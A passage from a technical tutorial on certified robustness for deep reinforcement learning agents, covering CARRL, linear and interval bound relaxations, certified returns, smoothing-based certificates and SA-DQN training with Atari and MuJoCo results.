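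The two minima occur at different states. CARRL bounds each action separately, and the same observation may not be worst for every action. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) instead describes CARRL as passing the worst observation to the trained network.

| Lower bound from | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.5 | 1.3 | $a_1$ |
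| IBP | 1.5 | 1.3 | $a_1$ |
| Fast-Lin | 1.10 | 1.3 | $a_2$ |
| CROWN, adaptive slopes | 1.0 | 1.3 | $a_2$ |
| Linear program | 1.5 | 1.3 | $a_1$ |

Fast-Lin and CROWN choose the wrong action here, while IBP chooses the right one with less computation. The ReLU behind $a_1$ is undecided, so the linear bound on $a_1$ is loose, which lowers $a_1$ in the ranking. The bound on $a_2$ is exact because its ReLU is always on.

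Only the ranking matters to the rule. Write $Q_L(a)$ for the exact minimum of an action's score and $e(a)$ for the looseness of its bound. CARRL takes the action $a^*$ with the highest exact minimum if, for every other action $a$,

$$e(a^*) - e(a) \;<\; Q_L(a^*) - Q_L(a)$$

In the example, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.2, so the choice flips. If every bound were five points too low, the left side would be zero and the choice would be correct. Everett and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a correct choice, which is that the certified bounds are a strictly increasing function of the exact minima. This condition holds when no ReLU is undecided, because Fast-Lin is then exact. While running, the agent can check whether any ReLU is undecided.

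A second check covers some of the remaining cases. If the chosen action's certified bound is higher than a sampled score for each other action, exact minima would give the same choice, because a sampled score is never below the exact minimum. This check takes only a few ordinary passes through the network, but it can fail to confirm a correct choice.

### A limit on how much the choice can lose

CARRL also returns a number that limits how much worse its action can be than the best action for the true state $s_0$, which the agent never sees:

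$$0 \;\le\; \max_a Q(s_0,a) - Q(s_0,a_{\text{CARRL}}) \;\le\; \max_a Q_u(o,a) - Q_l(o,a_{\text{CARRL}})$$

Here $Q_u$ is the certified upper bound, which the verifier computes in the same way as the lower bound. Because the true state is in the set, no action's score there exceeds the highest upper bound, and the chosen action's score there is at least its lower bound. Everett and colleagues call the difference between these two bounds a certificate of sub-optimality.

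The inequality holds for every action, not only the one CARRL chooses. The first term on the right is the same for all actions, so the action with the highest lower bound also has the smallest certificate.

An action's certificate can be larger than the largest possible loss from choosing that action. In the example, the highest upper bound is 3.7 (for $a_2$) and the exact lower bound of $a_1$ is 1.5, so the certificate for $a_1$ is 2.2. But $a_1$ can lose at most 1.5, because wherever $Q(a_2)$ reaches 3.7, $Q(a_1)$ is 2.2, not 1.5. For $a_2$, the certificate is 2.4 but the largest possible loss is only 0.9. Someone who wanted to limit the loss would therefore choose $a_2$ over CARRL's choice of $a_1$. CARRL maximizes the certified worst-case value, which suits tasks where the aim is to avoid a collision.

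Bounding the difference of two scores, as in the previous section, would tighten the certificate. Applying Fast-Lin to $Q(a_2) - Q(a_1)$ limits the loss from choosing $a_1$ to 1.65, but requires one backward pass for each other action.

Everett and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts from each action's lower bound a penalty proportional to the width of that action's score range. It favours actions whose value depends little on the uncertain inputs. Because the penalty also depends on the upper bounds, equal looseness in the lower bounds across actions is no longer enough to guarantee the same choice.

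### Cart-pole, collision avoidance and Pong

In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 200. Everett and colleagues trained a DQN with two layers of four units on clean observations, then perturbed all four inputs with the same radius and averaged the rewards over 200 random starts. Their attack moves the observation one step along the sign of the gradient, aiming to make the network prefer the worst action for the true state. At an attack radius of 0.075, the ordinary DQN's average reward fell from 200 to 105. CARRL, with a defence radius of 0.1, restored it to 200. Uniform random noise of magnitude 0.5 reduced the DQN's average reward less, to 145.

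The gain disappears if the defence radius is too large. In cart-pole, the average reward fell steeply at large defence radii, whatever the attack. The best defence radius was close to the attack radius under adversarial attack but smaller than the noise magnitude under uniform noise, presumably because adversarial perturbations lie at the edge of the set, while most noise samples fall well inside it.

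The collision-avoidance robot moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading. In the main test, the other agent walked straight to its goal without trying to avoid the robot, and each result averages 100 trials across five random seeds. As the defence radius grew, collisions fell under both attack and noise. Reward also rose until a radius of about 0.1, then dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. The strongest attack had a radius of 0.23, so a defence radius large enough to cover it is in the range where reward had already dropped sharply. At a radius of 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, a failure that collision counts alone would not show.

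The experiments only partly separate the possible reasons for the drop. Lütjens and colleagues first blame the Q-network, because a large set contains states far from the training data, where the network's scores may be wrong. They add that the robot might flee even with perfect scores if every action could lead to a collision. Fleeing earns 0 and colliding earns −0.25, so a pessimistic agent would flee. Loose bounds are a third possible reason, since the bounds get looser as the radius grows.

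The Pong experiment is relevant to the last of these because its bounds are exact. The adversary displaced the ball by up to 7 pixels, and CARRL ran the network on every possible ball position instead of relaxing it. Across 50 games for each combination of attack and defence radius, reward peaked when the two radii were about equal, then declined as the defence radius grew further. An overly large set can therefore make the agent too cautious even without relaxation error.

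Everett and colleagues' Pong result provides no evidence about certified bounds on an Atari network. The agent used a standard DQN with three convolutional layers, but the defence only ran a handful of ordinary forward passes, one for each possible shift of the ball. It also assumed that the adversary could move only the ball, and only downwards. If the adversary could change every pixel, there would be far too many images to enumerate.

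A simpler defence in the collision task would treat the other agent as bigger, so that its body covers all its possible positions. In the two situations that Everett and colleagues plotted, this was more cautious than using the certified bounds, because it lowered the scores further. They also tested CARRL when the robot's observations were perfect but the other agent deliberately steered towards it. Allowing for position uncertainty reduced collisions here too, though it improved reward less than it did against false observations. CARRL has no guarantee for this case, because its uncertainty set covers errors in what the robot observes, not changes in how the other agent behaves.

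Computing the bounds takes little time on these networks. In cart-pole, a pass with bounds took 0.68 milliseconds on one processor, against 0.24 without them. The 1.85 milliseconds given earlier for collision avoidance is an average with a standard deviation of 1.62, and that variation matters to a controller with a fixed deadline. The 2019 version needed about 20 milliseconds per decision because it queried the network separately for each of the 11 actions.

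### Fast-Lin against the linear program

Everett and colleagues tested whether a tighter bound would have helped by running the collision-avoidance agent with Fast-Lin's bounds and with the full linear program, at a range of attack and defence radii. The two versions took the same action on more than 99% of steps at defence radii below 0.1, but differed more often at larger radii.

Fast-Lin and the linear program gave almost the same reward curves. Fast-Lin did slightly better when the defence radius was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large. Because its bounds are looser, and so lower, its agent behaves as if the radius were a little larger than the one set. An experimenter who tunes the defence radius for reward can therefore compensate for some of the looseness without noticing it.

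So for small radii on this task, the extra computation changed almost nothing. This result is limited in scope, since few of this small network's ReLUs are likely to be undecided at a small radius. The comparison is also between two relaxations, not with the exact minimum, so both could be wrong in the same way on the steps where they agree.

At large radii a tighter bound did change the robot's behaviour. Everett, Habibi and How (2020, *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*) returned to collision avoidance with a position uncertainty of ±0.5 metres. Their method splits the set of possible positions into cells, bounds the network on each cell with CROWN, and uses the lowest result as the bound for the whole set. It samples the network's output at random to decide which cells to split further. With the old bounds the robot made a wide detour and took 9 seconds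 to reach its goal. With the new ones it took 7 seconds and still avoided the other agent. The reported 22% gain in navigation efficiency matches the difference between those two times, so it seems to come from a single encounter illustrated in the paper.

Splitting works well because few inputs are uncertain. On a network with two inputs and one layer of 100 units, 100 bound computations on cells reduced the error of Fast-Lin's lower bounds from 0.278 to 0.0017 with one splitting method and to 0.0039 with another. On a network with four inputs, the same number of computations reduced it only from 6.18 to 0.82 and 0.74, respectively. Splitting is unlikely to work well on an Atari network with 28,224 inputs, because halving the ranges of a few inputs barely shrinks the set.

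In the same measurements, IBP's error grew from about five times Fast-Lin's with one hidden layer to about 70 times with several layers of 100 units. On those deeper networks, CROWN's error was less than half of Fast-Lin's. If an agent ranked actions by IBP bounds on a deep network trained only for reward, the ranking would mostly reflect how loose each bound was, unless the looseness was similar for every action.

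### Limits and later work

CARRL used relaxed bounds on networks with 8 and 128 ReLUs, whereas an Atari Q-network has about 22,000. Its experiments don't show whether the ranking of actions would still hold with the looser bounds of a network that large.

The attack is also weak because it takes a single gradient step and is designed against the ordinary greedy policy. An adversary who knew about CARRL could instead look for an observation at which a bad action has the highest lower bound. The reward of 200 in cart-pole was measured without such an adversary, so it gives little evidence of how CARRL would perform against one.

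*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) addresses this problem and another one. CARRL's Q-network learns values that assume the agent will act well on true observations from the next step onwards, which it won't do under attack. Sun and Zheng use the same worst-case rule during training. Their simulated adversary picks the observation that makes this rule choose the worst action, and the training target includes that action's value. The Q-values then describe the cautious policy the agent will follow.

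They also point out that the rule is pessimistic. The true state and the imagined worst state each lie within ε of the observation, so they can be 2ε apart. Remembering past observations can shrink the set of possible states. The earlier reading of 0.54 puts the true value between 0.49 and 0.59, so if the agent's action adds exactly 0.10, the next value must lie between 0.59 and 0.69. If the next reading is 0.70, that reading alone allows 0.65 to 0.75, but the two ranges together leave only 0.65 to 0.69. CARRL uses only the current reading, so it would consider the whole range from 0.65 to 0.75.

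Computing such intersections is infeasible for large continuous state spaces, so Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network to predict a few possible true states from past observations and actions. The agent takes the minimum Q-value over those states. This minimum is not certified, because the true state may not be among them.

Most later certification research does not change how the agent chooses its actions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews CARRL alongside three methods that average a policy over random noise and then bound how much an adversary can change the result. One of them, *CROP* (2021), finds a radius for each state within which the action stays the same. It also bounds the reward of a whole episode, whereas CARRL's certificate covers a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification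 of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this limit as the general weakness of step-by-step verification, because a policy can be robust at each step and still reach an unsafe state as small errors add up over a long episode.

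## From bounded Q-values to certified actions and returns

When an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, small errors do not have to add up over an episode. A perturbation that leaves the greedy action unchanged has no effect on the game at all. An action certificate proves that this holds in one state. If $a^*$ is the greedy action at the true state $s$, the certificate is a proof that

$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left[\, Q(\hat s,a^*) - Q(\hat s,a) \,\right] > 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*$$

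A verifier can certify an action whenever the action's certified margin over each of the other actions is positive. The action certification rate, which Zhang and colleagues reported for their Atari agents, is the share of steps in an episode with a certified action.

### When every step has a certificate

Suppose the environment is deterministic and every step of an unperturbed episode has a certificate. An attacked episode begins in the same true state, and the certificate guarantees the same first action. The environment therefore gives the same reward and moves to the same next state, where the next certificate applies. By induction, the two episodes match to the end, so the natural reward of the unperturbed episode is also its certified return.

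If the environment is random, the observed episode is only one of many possible ones, so the argument requires a certificate in every state the agent could reach, including those it did not visit. Published rates are also rounded, so a rate of 1.000 could include one uncertified step in 2,000.

### Uncertified steps multiply the possible episodes

At a step without a certificate, the bounds may still rule out some actions. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, count an action as possible if its certified upper bound is at least as high as the highest certified lower bound of any action. This set contains every action the adversary can trigger. If some perturbation makes action $i$ greedy, its score there is at least as high as every other action's score, so its upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound.

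The set can contain actions that no perturbation would make the agent take. In the two-action network from earlier, the interval upper bound on $Q(a_2)$, 2.2, is above the lower bound on $Q(a_1)$, 1.5, so the set includes $a_2$ even though the agent always takes $a_1$. Fast-Lin's bound on the difference between the two Q-values would have excluded $a_2$.

A spurious action matters more in an episode than in a single decision, because everything that could follow it also counts as possible. In the three-state ring, for example, the best policy for an agent that starts in S1 and takes four steps is to move to S2 and stay there, which earns an undiscounted reward of 4. If a state has no certificate, both actions count as possible whenever the agent is in it.

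| States without a certificate | Possible action sequences | Lowest total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| S2 | 4 | 3 |
| S2 and S3 | 7 | 2 |
| S1, S2 and S3 | 16 | 0 |

If the adversary can change the action only in S2, an exact verifier finds four sequences and a certified return of 3, which is the true worst case. A looser verifier that also fails to certify the action in S3 must include a sequence in which the agent leaves S2, then S3, and returns to S1, so its certified return is 2. For the same network and adversary, a verifier that fails in every state gives a certified return of 0.

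Atari episodes are much longer. If 98% of steps are certified, an episode of 1,000 steps has 20 uncertified steps. With two possible actions at each of these, and the same certification rate on every branch, there are about a million possible action sequences.

### Absolute and greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues derive two measures from this tree of possible episodes. To compute the absolute worst-case reward (AWC), their algorithm searches the whole tree. It keeps a list of game states, each with the reward collected on the way there. It takes a state off the list, computes the bounds, tries every possible action in the simulator and adds each resulting state to the list with its updated reward. When a game ends, the algorithm compares its total reward with the lowest so far, and it stops when the list is empty.

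If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the AWC is a certified return, meaning a lower bound on the reward under any allowed attack. But the search tree grows exponentially with episode length, so the search is practical only for short stretches of play.

The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) follows a single path through the tree. At each step the algorithm computes the same set of possible actions, takes the one with the lowest Q-value, and adds the reward. Each step requires one evaluation with bounds.

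The GWC is an estimate of the worst-case return. It can be too low because loose bounds can include actions that no perturbation can cause. It can also be too high, because the action with the lowest Q-value isn't always the most damaging one. Suppose a perturbation can push the agent into either of two actions, with Q-values 8 and 9. The first guarantees a return of 8. The second leads to a return of 9 if the agent then plays correctly, but a further perturbation can reduce it to 0. The greedy rule picks the first action and gives a GWC of 8, while the full search gives 0.

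In a deterministic game the GWC path is one of the paths in the AWC tree, so the GWC is never below the AWC. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the difference in Freeway, where the player scores a point each time a chicken crosses a busy road. To keep the tree small, they checked only whether the agent scored its first point within the first 80 steps. For the AWC, an episode counted as a success only if every possible sequence of actions scored. At radii of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 brightness steps, the two measures agreed on every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed on 37 of 40, and the GWC overestimated the worst case on the other three.

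The agreement is good, but the test was easy. It used one game and one agent trained with interval bounds, and its outcome was a single point early in the game. A full game gives the greedy path more chances to miss a trap like the one above.

Neither measure helps much when the bounds are loose. In Road Runner, Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN agent had a certification rate of 0.602 at a radius of 1/255 and a GWC of 0, while the PGD attack reduced its reward only to 44,300. Its true worst-case reward could be anywhere between 0 and 44,300.

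### Why a high certification rate can go with a low reward

An action certificate applies to whatever action the agent prefers, even a bad one. In the ring, the policy that always stays has a certification rate of 100% but earns nothing from S1. The mismatch is milder on Freeway, where SA-DQN had a slightly higher certification rate than RADIAL-DQN, the agent of Oikarinen and colleagues (1.000 versus 0.998), but a lower GWC (30.0 versus 33.25).

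The rate also weights every step equally, although one wrong action early in a game can put the agent on a path that shares little with the certified one. A rate measured on the original path contains no information about the states on the new one. In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, a variant of RADIAL-DQN trained with a different loss had certificates for 95% of its steps but a GWC of 2.45. Weak play explains part of that low GWC, since the variant scored only 9.9 without any attack.

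However, many uncertified steps are harmless because several actions are equally good. RADIAL-DQN's certification rate in Pong was only 0.894, yet it won every point even on the greedy worst-case path. *CROP* computed a certified radius for each state in Pong, found that the radius rose and fell periodically through the game, and suggested that training could take account of states such as those where the ball is flying towards the paddle.

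Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the GWC indicates robustness better than the certification rate, citing Freeway and Pong. The Pong example is weaker than they suggest. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both had a GWC of 21.0 at a radius of 1/255, but a PGD attack at 5/255 separated them, with SA-DQN losing by almost 20 points. Neither the certification rate nor the GWC at 1/255 could have predicted that loss.

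### Bounding the return through a learned model

Certificates for classifiers lead directly to a certified accuracy, the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed perturbation. Zhang and colleagues thought a comparable certified reward was infeasible for most tasks because the environment's dynamics and rewards are too complex. Searching the tree of episodes avoids analysing the dynamics, but it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. It also needs a short list of actions, which doesn't exist for a walking robot whose joints accept any torque in a range.

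Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, attempt it for this harder case with CAROL, a method that trains a neural network to predict the next state and reward, then propagates bounds alternately through the policy and this learned model. Abstract interpretation is a program verification technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. CAROL uses boxes, which give a range for each coordinate, so the computation is IBP applied across time steps.

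The verifier starts each pass from one sampled state. It widens this state by ε to cover every observation the adversary could show, and passes the resulting box through the policy to get a box of actions. It then passes the actions and the unwidened box of true states through the learned model, and widens the output by the model's measured error to get a range for the reward and a box for the next state. After $T$ steps, the verifier adds up the lower ends of the reward ranges, and it averages these totals over $N$ sampled starts.

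The paper works through a two-step example. The state starts at 1, and the policy's action equals the observed state. The next state is the state plus the action plus zero-mean noise, and the reward is the state plus the action. Without an adversary, the expected total reward is 6. If the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5. In expectation, the next state then lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the second observation between 1 and 3, and the total reward between 4 and 8. The lower bound is exact because shifting both observations down by 0.5 gives an expected total reward of 4.

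Boxes do much worse when the policy corrects errors. Suppose the action is minus the observed state, which steers the state back to zero, and there is no noise. After every step the true state lies within 0.5 of zero, since the only error left is the latest perturbation. But a box does not record that the action depends on the state, so it adds the two ranges. Its half-width is 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after two, 3.5 after three and 511.5 after ten. The same loss of dependence makes IBP loose inside a network, and here it happens again at every time step. A linear relaxation that kept its formulas across time steps would cancel the state against its negative in the action and remain exact.

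CAROL trains the policy to keep these bounds close to the ordinary reward. The training loss includes the difference between the reward in the model without an attack and the certified lower bound. A multiplier increases the weight of this term whenever the difference exceeds a set tolerance. Yang and colleagues use interval bounds over a single step during training and CROWN for the final evaluation.

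Their guarantee is probabilistic. Let $\hat R$ be the average lower bound and $R$ the expected reward under the strongest adversary. The chance that the following inequality holds is at least $1-\delta$:

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\delta N}} \;-\; \left(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\right) C$$

The second term allows for the limited number of samples, and Var is the variance of the lower bound across samples. The third allows for errors in the learned model, assuming that for any state and action the model is within the measured error of the real environment with probability at least $1-\delta_E$. The constant $C$ grows with the horizon and depends on how strongly the policy and the model amplify differences between states. The theorem also requires the randomness in the environment to be Gaussian and independent of the state and action.

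The accuracy assumption is the hardest to check. The experimenters measure the model's error on held-out data from recorded episodes, but an attacked agent may end up in states that those episodes never visited. The corrections are also large. The experiments used 25 starting states, which makes the second term about 0.9 standard deviations of the sampled bound at 95% confidence. They also used $\delta_E = 0.1$, which makes the factor in front of $C$ 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. The certified results in the paper are values of $\hat R$, before either correction is subtracted.

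For discrete actions, as in a Q-network, the paper has a second theorem that assumes a deterministic environment. Its correction for model error is $T$ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. Subtracting this much gives a bound no higher than the lowest possible total reward, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing useful. The proof supports multiplying the correction by the same factor $1-(1-\delta_E)^T$ as before, which makes it smaller, but with the values above it still removes 88% of the range of possible total reward at 20 steps.

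The experiments covered four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. CAROL's certified rewards were higher than those of its base algorithm without the robustness term. They also exceeded those of PPO versions of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN when Yang and colleagues certified all the policies on the same separately trained models. So training for a certified return made it easier to obtain one, at least over short horizons. The certified reward was already poor at 10 steps in Ant and at 20 in HalfCheetah, whereas a full episode has 1,000. The test radius was 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the training radii. Setting the model's error to zero raised the bounds and kept them reasonable for longer in Walker2d, so part of the looseness came from the learned model and not from the relaxation.

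The robustness term did not ruin ordinary performance. Under an attack at the training radius that tries to change the actions as much as possible, CAROL's reward in Ant was 5,362, compared with 406 for the base algorithm and 5,327 for the PPO version of SA-DQN. In Walker2d, CAROL's reward was 3,774, below the 4,444 for the PPO version of SA-DQN.

### Certificates for a policy with added noise

Randomised smoothing avoids bounds on the layers of a network altogether. In *CROP*, the agent averages each action's Q-value over many copies of the observation with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The average changes slowly as the observation changes, whatever the network looks like inside, and this gives a certified radius for the smoothed choice:

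$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averaged scores of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's output range is 0 to 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the radius is 0.127σ.

The radius limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which makes it hard to compare with the earlier results. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.33. In the CROP experiments, Freeway agents tolerated σ up to 1.0, but most Pong agents needed σ between about 0.01 and 0.03. At σ = 0.03, a radius of 0.33 would require the two inverse-normal values to differ by about 22, which no realistic number of noise samples could establish. In Pong, this kind of smoothing can therefore certify only much smaller perturbations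 than interval bounds or linear relaxations can for agents trained with those methods.

*CROP* also searches the tree of possible episodes, much as the AWC does, but gradually raises the radius and adds branches as more actions become possible. It prunes the tree and stores earlier results to reduce the search. In a deterministic environment, this gives an absolute lower bound on the smoothed policy's reward. For agents with strong certificates in Freeway, the bound equalled the reward under a PGD attack over a wide range of radii, so it was exact at those radii. In Pong, it was above zero only for small σ and small perturbations.

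Other bounds treat the whole noisy episode as one random outcome. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known bound of this kind, which assumes that the perturbations in an episode, taken together, have Euclidean length at most τ. If the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it reaches that return under attack with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tau/\sigma)$. An agent that succeeds in 97.7% of noisy episodes without an attack still succeeds in at least 84% when τ equals σ, but the guarantee falls to 16% when τ is 3σ. The bound holds in random environments and for networks of any size. Because τ covers the whole episode, an adversary who spreads it evenly over 1,000 steps has only about τ/32 for each step.

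According to Wang and colleagues, the certified return drops quickly to zero as the radius grows, and the noise greatly reduces reward even without an attack. CAMP's training therefore widens the gap between the two highest Q-values under noise, while a second network, trained in the ordinary way, keeps the agent's choices sensible. They report certified returns up to twice those of earlier methods. In the same line of work, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) give risk-sensitive bounds for agents that weight bad episodes more heavily than a plain average would.

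All of these certificates apply to the policy with noise, and they hold only with high probability because they rely on sampling. If an engineer certifies the noisy agent and then removes the noise to recover the lost reward, the certificate does not cover the resulting agent.

### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Even when a certificate shows that no small change to an input would alter the output, users can't tell from it whether someone has already altered the input. They also worry that users will take "guaranteed" to mean more than the mathematics supports.

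In the two-action network, for example, the right action at the true state (1, 0) is $a_1$. An adversary who exceeds the assumed radius of 0.6 and shows the agent the observation (1, −2) makes it take $a_2$, which scores 3 against 1.5 for $a_1$. Within 0.6 of that observation, $Q(a_2)$ is at least 1.8 and $Q(a_1)$ at most 1.7, so even interval bounds certify the wrong action. An operator who relied on the certificate would be falsely reassured during the attack.

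Oikarinen and colleagues do not call their training method a certified defence because it cannot provide certificates for states the agent has not yet seen. They also warn that limits on the change to each pixel do not account for other kinds of change, such as shifts in brightness or contrast. Dimming a whole screen by five brightness steps out of 255 is hard for a human player to notice, but a certificate with a radius of one step does not cover it.

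## Training with a tighter relaxation: SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues tested a deep Q-network trained only for reward on four Atari games. Its action certification rate was zero on all four, even at a radius of one brightness step. Their method, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), changes the training loss so that the network learns Q-values a verifier can certify. It starts from a theorem about how much reward an attacker can take away.

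### From lost reward to changed actions

Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the value of a policy without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the strongest adversary. The theorem bounds the difference by how much the policy's action probabilities can change:

$$\max_s \left[ V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s) \right] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

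The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The constant is $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right] R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in one step. The proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy that acts in $s$ the way the original policy acts in $\hat s$, then applies a known inequality for the difference in value between two policies.

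Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the constant should be $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The original proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one of its two terms. With γ = 0.99, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, so it makes little practical difference.

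A Q-network always takes its greedy action, so the distance can only be 0 or 1. If no perturbation changes the action in any state, the bound on the loss is zero. If a perturbation changes it in even one state, the bound is 20,000 for rewards between −1 and 1, although no policy can lose more than 200. The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep a Q-network's greedy action fixed under perturbation, but no useful estimate of the loss when the action changes.

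Andam and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that averages the distance over the states the unattacked agent visits. For a Q-network, this average is the share of steps at which the adversary changes the action, with early steps weighted more heavily. Even this bound falls below 200 only when the share is below 1%.

### The penalty and its margin

Because the distance jumps between 0 and 1, gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a hinge penalty, summed over the states in a training batch:

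$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \left[ Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*) \right],\; -c \right\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the greedy action at the unperturbed state $s$, and $c$ is a small positive constant. The inner expression is the worst-case margin with its sign reversed. If the worst perturbation puts another action 0.5 ahead of $a^*$, the penalty is 0.5. If $a^*$ stays 0.3 ahead even under the worst perturbation, the penalty is −0.3. Once the worst-case margin reaches $c$, the penalty stays at −$c$ and no longer affects the weights. With $c = 0$, the penalty would stop affecting the weights as soon as $a^*$ was barely safe, and with no limit it would keep pushing the Q-values apart.

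The penalty works like the one used to train robust image classifiers, with the greedy action $a^*$ in place of the correct label. Unlike a label, $a^*$ comes from the network itself and can change from one update to the next. Like a certificate, the penalty protects the current greedy action whether it is good or bad. Only the ordinary Q-learning loss contains information about which action earns more.

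SA-DQN has two versions. One uses PGD to compute a lower bound on the inner maximum, and the other uses a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound. Lowering the upper bound also limits the true penalty, and when the bound falls below zero, the action in that state is certified robust.

The relaxation's tightness affects when the penalty acts. In the two-input network from earlier, $a_1$ leads by 1.5 at the observation (1, 0). Suppose $c$ is 1. For small radii, the true worst-case margin is 1.5 − 2ε, which falls to 1 at a radius of 0.25. The linear relaxation gives the same margin there because neither ReLU is undecided. Interval bounds give a margin of 1.5 − 4ε, which falls to 1 at a radius of 0.125. Between those two radii, a penalty computed with interval bounds would change the network's weights even though its true worst-case margin is still above 1.

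### One training step

Zhang and colleagues use a Double DQN that takes a single frame as input. Its convolutional layers feed two fully connected branches of 512 units.

1. The agent plays on true observations, with occasional random actions, and stores the transition. No adversary interferes with the game during training.
2. The algorithm draws 32 stored transitions, favouring those with large prediction errors.
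3. For each transition, it computes the usual target $y$ and the temporal-difference loss, a measure of how far $Q(s,a)$ is from $y$. They use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.
4. It finds the greedy action $a^*$ in each sampled state under the current weights. For every other action, it uses IBP+backward to compute an upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)$ over the perturbation set.
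5. It takes the largest of these bounds, or −$c$ if that is higher, as the penalty for the state.
6. It multiplies the penalties by a weight κ, adds them to the temporal-difference losses, averages over the batch and takes one gradient step.

The two parts of the loss can adjust the scores of different actions. The temporal-difference loss adjusts the score of the action the agent took when it stored the transition, while the penalty adjusts the scores of the current greedy action and its closest rival. The bounds in step 4 are computed from the network's weights, so the gradient passes through them as it would through extra layers.

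The weight κ was 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. Training lasted 6 million steps, with no penalty for the first 1.5 million. The radius then rose from 0 to 1/255 over 4 million steps and stayed there for the last 500,000. A gradual increase presumably lets the network adapt while the bounds are still tight. On Road Runner, Zhang and colleagues also had to refresh the older copy of the network every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000 for training to converge well in such a short run.

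SA-DQN was trained with IBP+backward rather than plain IBP because IBP's looser bounds were expected to make training unstable. The tradeoff was a training time of about 50 hours, compared with 15 for a plain DQN.

### When Q-values are close together

Oikarinen and colleagues object that SA-DQN requires a fixed margin of 1 between the Q-values of the greedy action and the other actions, while the true Q-values in many states differ by less. To meet the requirement, the network has to raise the higher Q-value and lower the other, which makes both inaccurate.

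Such states are probably common. Atari training clips each reward to between −1 and 1, and with γ = 0.99 an action that only delays everything by one step is worth 1% less than the best action. If the best action is worth 10, the gap is 0.1. The gap reaches 1 only when the best action is worth 100, the highest value possible with clipped rewards, as in the three-state ring. An accurate Q-network would therefore incur the penalty in many states even with unperturbed observations.

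A simplified calculation shows how large the error can become. Suppose the network can set each score independently and the agent always takes the greedy action. The penalty pushes that action's score up with a constant force κ, and the temporal-difference loss pulls it back with a force equal to the error. The two balance when the score is κ above its target. But the target contains the next state's score, which is also too high, so the errors add up to as much as κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1, as large as the margin.

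Oikarinen and colleagues compared predicted Q-values with the discounted reward collected over an episode of Freeway. SA-DQN's predictions were consistently too high, and more biased than RADIAL-DQN's. SA-DQN's penalty widens the gap in favour of whichever action currently has the highest Q-value, rather than raising all Q-values equally, so a wrong preference is harder for the temporal-difference loss to reverse.

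In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a decline of this kind on the game BankHeist, where SA-DQN's reward fell during training both with and without an attack. They attribute this to a robustness objective that diverges from the ordinary Q-learning loss and leads the agent to learn worse actions. Their curves don't isolate the margin's effect, so other causes are possible.

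### Results on four Atari games

The 2020 results are averages over 50 episodes per agent at a radius of 1/255. The attack uses 10 PGD steps per frame to try to make the network choose any action other than its greedy one.

| Game | Agent | Natural reward | Reward under 10-step PGD | Action certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Plain DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
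| | SA-DQN, relaxation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | Plain DQN | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN, PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0 |
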